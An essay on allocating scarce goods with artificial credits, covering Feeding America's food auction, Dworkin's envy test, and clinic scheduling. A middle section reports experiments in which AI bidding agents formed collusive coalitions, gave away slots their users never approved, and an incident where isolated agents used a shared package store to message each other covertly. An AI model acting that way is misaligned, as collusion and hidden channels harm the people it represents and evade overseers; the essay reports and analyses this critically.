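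*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022), the published version of the 2016 paper, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks received 72% more pounds per client than large ones. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds a year. Feeding America could now accept food it might once have turned down for fear of not placing it in time, and food banks could sell their own surplus to each other for shares. Other things may have contributed to the rise, but about 50 million pounds of it came in the first seven months.

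Altmann's *Choice by Design* separately estimates, from 26,617 auctions held between 2014 and 2017, that the gain over the old queue was equivalent to having 32.7% more food. On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off, and none was significantly worse off. Only 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, while 48% came from offering many loads at the same time, so that food banks could compare them before committing. A clinic could probably get some of that second benefit without a currency by releasing a week's appointments together instead of one by one.

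### Dworkin's auction and the envy test

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a similar auction to explain what an equal share of resources would be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes his example, in which shipwreck survivors agree that a fair division of an island's resources must pass an envy test, under which nobody "would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to his own bundle". An *Editors' Note* to an essay by the economist Hal Varian traces this idea to Varian and fellow economist Duncan Foley.

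The test is too weak by itself. If Hillside and Lakeside each take half of both loads, neither can envy the other, because their bundles are identical, but both would be better off with one whole load each. Dworkin therefore gives every survivor the same number of tokens and adds an auctioneer, who adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Someone who wants what many others want pays more for it and gets less of everything else. Any differences in what the survivors end up with, which may be large, come only from their different choices.

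In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose bidding with equal credits for AI agents. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and the user's agent would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. Agents would need their users' permission to bid, and large bids might need separate approval. The result should depend on what users want, not on who has the most capable agent.

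Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other arrangement. They also consider letting people exchange the agents' currency for ordinary money, under some oversight. That would be a mistake for scarce medical care, because patients who were short of money would sell their credits and the auction would soon favour the rich. Feeding America doesn't let food banks exchange shares for money.

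Dworkin's auction can also fail the envy test when people bid for appointments. Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that there is no conceptual connection between the auction and the test. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each and both badly need the same appointment. Both will bid 100, and the clinic will have to choose between them at random. The loser keeps 100 credits but would gladly swap them for the appointment, so the result fails the test. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes Dworkin's auction as one in which the lots are divided again and again until nobody wishes to repeat the process, which a clinic can't do with an appointment.

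### What AI agents did with credits

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents behave when they bid for a scarce resource. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program, using only a finished copy of it and its documentation. The agents shared one machine and needed time on it to run or test anything. Each agent had a budget of 1,000 credits and a deadline of 25 minutes per task, and worked through up to four tasks.

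Before each turn on the machine, each agent stated which place in line it wanted, how long it wanted the machine, and how much it would bid. The agents could then send each other private messages. Finally, each agent submitted a ballot proposing an order, and a scheduler used the ballots to assign times.

The agents had instructions to treat bids as the main basis for the order, but those running on stronger recent models added their own rules. They broke ties by task number, took turns and repaid favours. One agent had bid 300, more than its rival, but gave up first place because the rival was close to its deadline. Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify the agents' behaviour, including how often they formed coalitions (agreements to favour each other in later rounds).

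| Model | Rounds in which agents formed a coalition | Rounds in which a coalition shut out another agent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 27% | None recorded |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | 3% |
| Four older or smaller models | None recorded | None recorded |

Some of this behaviour is considerate, but it can harm the people the agents represent. If Ana's agent promises Ben's agent to take turns, Carla's credits may buy less than they should. Kumar and colleagues compare such arrangements to bid rotation, a form of collusion in which bidders agree on who will win each time. Ana may also lose out if her agent later keeps a promise she never approved by giving up a slot she needs.

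These deals were easier in the experiment than they would be at Feeding America, because the agents' ballots could override the bids. Feeding America's auction gives the load to the highest bidder. Under that rule, agents couldn't vote for their friends, but they could still agree to stay out of each other's auctions. Food banks can also bid jointly, but they do it openly, through the system.

An allocator could ban private messages, though this may be hard to enforce. Kumar and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board. An allocator could also limit memory, since GLM-5.3 agents formed no coalitions when they could not remember earlier rounds. But an agent that can't remember past prices, or what Ana has already tried, will probably serve her badly.

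In another test, one of the five agents received 500 extra credits. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent came first in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the richer agent won 84% of contested rounds with a full budget and still won 53% when its budget was nearly gone. The extra credits therefore helped GPT-5.6 Luna much more than GLM-5.3. This suggests that equal credits won't make up for differences between agents, although the experiment didn't put different models in the same market. Bids also kept rising when budgets were unequal, whereas average bids fell when budgets were equal.

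The bids were not a reliable sign of urgency either. In the second task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid an average of 131 credits, compared with 39 for agents with more time. In the third, the agents close to their deadlines bid less than the others, averaging 70 credits compared with 225. Kumar and colleagues think the agents had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish, and let others go ahead. That is sensible for a coding task, but if a patient's agent bids low, a clinic can't tell whether she can wait or whether the agent has decided that her case is hopeless.

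Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' informal rules helped or hurt the group as a whole. Finding out would require, among other things, comparing the results with those of a central scheduler, which could also show whether the bidding was worth the effort.

### Equal credits and unequal need

Equal credits work badly for patients when some need much more care than others. An example would be a system that gave each patient 100 credits a year and made them bid for every visit.

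| Patient | Visits needed this year | Credits per visit |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy person who wants a check-up | 1 | 100 |
| Ana | 2 | 50 |
| Ben, who needs tests and treatment | 5 | 20 |

The healthiest person can bid the most credits for each visit. Ben is sicker than the other two, so he will lose to either of them whenever they want the same slot.

The clinic could give more credits to people with greater need, as Feeding America does for food banks. If Ben received 500 credits and Ana 200, all three could spend 100 per visit. But the clinic would then have to measure need, and patients could gain credits by reporting false symptoms, so it would have to check their claims as carefully as a clinic that ranks patients directly. A larger yearly budget also doesn't ensure that Ben gets an urgent visit before somebody else gets a routine one.

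Dworkin had a different reply. He imagined an insurance market in which everyone faced the same risk of a disability and nobody knew who would be affected, and based compensation on how much an average person would pay for cover. Suppose one person in 100 will develop a serious illness, and each person would have given up 4 of their 100 credits to insure against it. The allocator then gives 96 credits to each healthy person and 496 to the person who falls ill. This answers the objection that equal shares are unfair to the unlucky, and it gives a reason for a particular amount of compensation. But somebody has to guess what people would have paid, and a small change in the guess makes a large difference to the patient, who would get 298 credits if the guess were 2 credits each instead of 4.

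Weighting by need works for food partly because the Goal Factor and the bids provide different information. The Goal Factor measures an area's total need for food, which headquarters can estimate from poverty figures, while the bids show which foods the area needs this week, which only the food bank knows. A clinic could divide decisions in the same way. A nurse would decide how soon each patient must be seen, and patients would use credits only to choose among the times and places that meet that deadline.

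### When there is no next time

Prendergast gives two reasons why an artificial currency suits Feeding America. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses an auction will soon find something else it wants. Food banks also operate for many years, so they have good reason to save their shares.

A patient who will die without a liver has no reason to save credits. If ten such patients have 100 credits each, all of their agents should bid 100, and the allocator can't use the bids to choose between them. If patients can keep credits from earlier years, the liver goes to whoever has saved the most, perhaps because that person was healthy until last month. Lending credits doesn't help, since every patient would borrow as much as possible. Giving the most credits to the sickest patient would put that patient first, but an ordinary priority list would do the same without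 the risk of an agent bidding badly.

Feeding America has faced a milder version of this problem. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) describes a food bank in Missouri that wanted a truckload of baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted other supplies. A food bank in New York won it for 40,000 shares, and spent more shares on formula that day than the Missouri food bank had in total. New York's families may have needed the formula just as badly, but their food bank may also have had more shares because it serves more people. During such a shortage, Feeding America could take formula out of the auction and divide it according to the number of babies each food bank serves, since the need for formula is clear without bids.

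### Making bidding fairer between agents

Even when everyone has the right budget, an agent that predicts prices well can get more for its credits. Lakeside would have paid 60 shares for potatoes that it could have bought for 11. A clinic could reduce this advantage by publishing past prices and charging the winner the second-highest bid.

It could also do the bidding itself. Each patient would say how much they value each time, and one program would divide everyone's credits by the same rule, as in the example with cereal and potatoes. People without agents could answer the same questions by phone. Patients might still exaggerate how much they want a popular time, but they would no longer need an agent that can outguess other agents. Feeding America offers a simpler version of this service by bidding for its members. Patients would probably use the service much more than food banks have.

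Dialysis might be a good place to try such a system. Patients typically come three times a week, often for years, and many prefer the same hours. The hospital would guarantee everyone the treatment they need, however badly their agent bids, and use credits only to decide who comes when. A patient who lost the bidding for a Tuesday morning could save the credits for another week. Equal credits would be reasonable because illness usually doesn't give one patient a stronger claim to a particular hour than another. If a patient does have a stronger claim, for example because they become too weak to travel after dark, the hospital should assign them a suitable time before the bidding starts.
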